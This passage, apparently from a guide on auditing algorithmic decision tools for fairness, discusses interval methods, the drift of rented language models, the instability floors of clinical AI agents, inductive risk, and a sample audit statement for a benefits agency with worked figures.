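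An audit's conclusion can also depend on the method used to calculate its 95% interval. In one simulated setting, Ceross and Zhu ran 2,000 audits and calculated intervals by two standard bootstrap methods, using the same data and resamples. They counted an audit as conclusive if its interval lay entirely inside or entirely outside a half-point margin. Switching methods raised the number of correct conclusions from 78 to 376 and the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43. In 13 of those wrong cases, the auditor would have announced a reduction that had not happened. The two methods' intervals were equally wide, so an auditor could not have detected the problem from their width, nor from the number of conclusive audits.

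Whether updating a model appears to help or harm can depend on the population used to measure its effect. Ceross and Zhu used census survey data from 29 states to compare employment predictions for Black and white people. They measured how much regular updates changed the gap in false positive rates, compared with keeping the original model. Using the same predictions, they found that updating reduced the gap by 0.69 points when they counted each survey record once, but increased it by 0.53 points when they weighted each record by the number of people it represented. Updating raised the false positive rate for Black people in both calculations, so the smaller gap in the first came with worse results for that group.

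### Audits that expire

An organisation that rents a language model may not know when the model has changed. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models from several providers whether to invest in a start-up and how much, varying only the founder's name and university. The first audit was in September 2025. A year later, providers had retired two of the four models, and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same identifier.

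Facchini sent that model the same prompts again. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amount invested. A joint test of nine effects, including those of gender, origin and university, found that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005). No single effect changed significantly under a stricter test that allowed for differences between the 36 founder names and for the number of comparisons. Another run five weeks later found no detectable further change, which makes ordinary variation between runs a less likely explanation for the earlier one. But this result comes from one model, and Facchini could not tell what the provider had altered.

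The direction of the preference was more stable than its size. Models from five providers favoured founders from elite universities in all 16 runs of the original pitch, though Facchini does not claim that this is unfair. An auditor who relied on last year's figures could still look for the preference in the wrong place. DeepSeek's older model funded these founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, the elite group's advantage in the amount received fell from about €30,000 to €9,000.

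Under New York's law, an audit is valid for a year. Providers, however, promised at most six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, and some promised none. None of their contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same. A time limit alone is therefore inadequate for a rented model, and the organisation should repeat the audit whenever the model changes. It could also rerun a fixed set of test cases every week to catch unannounced changes.

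Changes in the population need a separate trigger. The AI Act, in the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, defines a "substantial modification" as an unplanned change to the system that affects its compliance or its intended purpose. A recession that changed who applies to the benefits agency would not fit this definition.

### How much results vary when nothing has changed

To tell whether something has affected an audit, an analyst needs to know how much the result would have varied anyway. Tomar tested this with census survey data and an automated audit that recommended one of five ways to train or adjust a model. When Tomar kept all the group labels and reran the audit with a different random seed, the recommendation changed in 53.8% of comparisons. Hiding some or all of the labels from the methods changed it in 37.3% of comparisons, so that result doesn't show that missing labels make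 such audits unreliable.

The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the comparisons with hidden labels used the same rows, while each rerun also drew a new sample of rows. A rerun on the same rows would probably have changed the recommendation less often, perhaps even less often than hiding some of the labels did. It is safer to conclude only that hiding labels changed the recommendation less often than redoing the whole audit did. Tomar also kept the full labels for measuring disparities, so the test does not show that an auditor can measure a disparity without them.

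The list of methods also affected the figures. When Tomar hid every label, the recommendation changed in 60.2% of comparisons, more than in the reruns. But without labels, three of the five methods produce identical models, so some of these changes were between methods that produce the same model. Counting the three as one method reduced the figure to 43.7%.

Language models add another source of variation, since they can give different answers to the same question. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical AI agent ten times on each of 16 invented patients without changing anything. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of paired comparisons, a rate they call the instability floor. The rate ranged from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

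Auditors of such agents often report a flip rate, which is how often a decision changes when they change only the patient's race, sex or other description. A flip rate no higher than the floor may look like evidence of fairness, but it isn't. Suppose an agent orders a test for 50% of patients described one way and 60% of the same patients described another way. If p and q are these two probabilities, the expected flip rate is

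p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 50%

Two runs with the first description also differ 50% of the time, since 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The flip rate therefore equals the floor, even though the second description raises the chance of a test by 10 percentage points. The difference appears in the direction of the flips, because 30% of pairs change in favour of a test and only 20% change against it. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend a statistical test that uses this direction, but it can still miss effects that are opposite for different patients.

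The benefits agency's tool applies fixed rules, so it should make the same decision every time it is given the same file. Two caseworkers may decide the same file differently, and the agency can measure how often this happens by giving some files to two of them.

### How the costs of mistakes set the standard of evidence

The agency must rely partly on values to decide how strong the evidence has to be before it acts. The philosopher Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) argues this for science in general. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough, given how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would ask for much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of a mistake in accepting or rejecting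 a hypothesis inductive risk.

The agency can mistakenly miss a real disparity or report one that does not exist. Suppose it samples 500 people from each group, and either there is no gap or group B's rate is 5 points higher. The table shows the chance of each mistake under three possible rules, assuming a standard error of 2.1 points in both cases.

| Report a disparity if group B's estimated rate is higher by at least | Chance of a false report if there is no gap | Chance of missing a 5-point gap |
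|---|---|---|
| 2.1 points | 16% | 8% |
| 4.1 points | 2.5% | 33% |
| 6.3 points | 0.1% | 73% |

Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely. The first rule has the lowest expected harm if missing the gap is ten times as harmful as a false report, and the second rule does if a false report is ten times as harmful. The conventional 5% significance test corresponds to the second rule, so an agency that uses it by default has in effect decided that false reports are worse.

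Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need only state how probable a hypothesis is and can leave decisions to others. An auditor could likewise publish an interval and let the agency decide. This is good practice, but it does not remove the problem. Rudner had already pointed out that anyone who states a probability accepts the claim that it is correct.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research. In studies of whether the pollutant dioxin causes cancer, pathologists had to classify slides of rat liver, some of which were ambiguous. Counting the ambiguous slides as tumours makes a false alarm more likely, and counting them as healthy makes a missed danger more likely. The agency's caseworkers face the same choice with files that could support either decision. If they treat every doubtful rejection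 as correct, they may hide a disparity before anyone calculates an interval.

Douglas later held that values may affect how much evidence someone demands but may not replace evidence. An auditor who cares about group B can reasonably act on weaker evidence of a gap, but caring about the group is not a reason to expect a larger gap.

False reports and missed disparities usually harm different people. The agency pays to replace a tool after a false report, while applicants lose benefits when an audit misses a real disparity. An agency that sets the standard of evidence alone therefore has a motive to set it too high. Ceross and Zhu recommend deciding what size of difference matters before seeing the results, and considering the consequences for each group and the views of the people affected.

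### A model audit statement

Here is how the agency might report an audit, with invented figures.

> This audit concerns eligible people whose applications version 3 of the screening tool decided between 1 January and 30 June 2026. The agency drew cases at random from its database, separately for groups A and B. The database lacks paper applications from one local office, which may include 1,000 eligible members of group B, or 5% of the group. Applicants stated their own group, and the figures leave out the 3% who did not answer. Caseworkers who could not see applicants' groups identified 1,960 eligible people in each group. The tool had wrongly rejected 196 of them in group A (10%) and 294 in group B (15%). In each group, caseworkers could not establish whether a further 40 rejected people were eligible, even after home visits. The tool wrongly rejected people in group B more often, by an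 estimated 5 percentage points. The 95% interval is 1.1 to 8.8 points, after allowing for chance and for every possible result in the 80 unresolved cases. This interval assumes that caseworkers judged eligibility correctly. When a second caseworker reviewed 400 files, the two disagreed on 3%, at similar rates in both groups. The tool made the same decisions when the agency ran the files through it again. The agency will introduce a second check of rejections. The audit does not establish that the gap exceeds 2 points, the level at which the agency has promised to replace the tool. This result expires on 30 June 2027, or earlier if the agency changes the tool, the application form or the eligibility rules, or if the share of applicants with irregular earnings in either group changes by more than 5 points.

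The interval combines worst-case bounds with sampling error. The gap is smallest if all 40 unresolved people in group A were eligible and none in group B were. The rates are then 11.8% (236/2,000) in group A and 15% in group B, a gap of 3.2 points. The gap is largest in the opposite case, where the rates are 10% in group A and 16.7% (334/2,000) in group B, a gap of 6.7 points. Sampling error extends the interval by about 2.1 points at each end.

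The missing paper applications could not by themselves reverse the finding. Even if the tool had wrongly rejected none of those 1,000 people, group B's rate would fall only from 15% to 14.25%, and the lower end of the interval would still be above zero. The statement includes a trigger for irregular earnings because the tool's wrongful rejection rate is 30 percentage points higher for people who have them, so a 5-point rise in their share of a group would add 1.5 points to that group's rate.

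The statement also shows the agency where more work would help. If caseworkers resolved the 80 remaining cases and the two rates stayed near 10% and 15%, the interval would narrow to about 3 to 7 points, enough to require a new tool.
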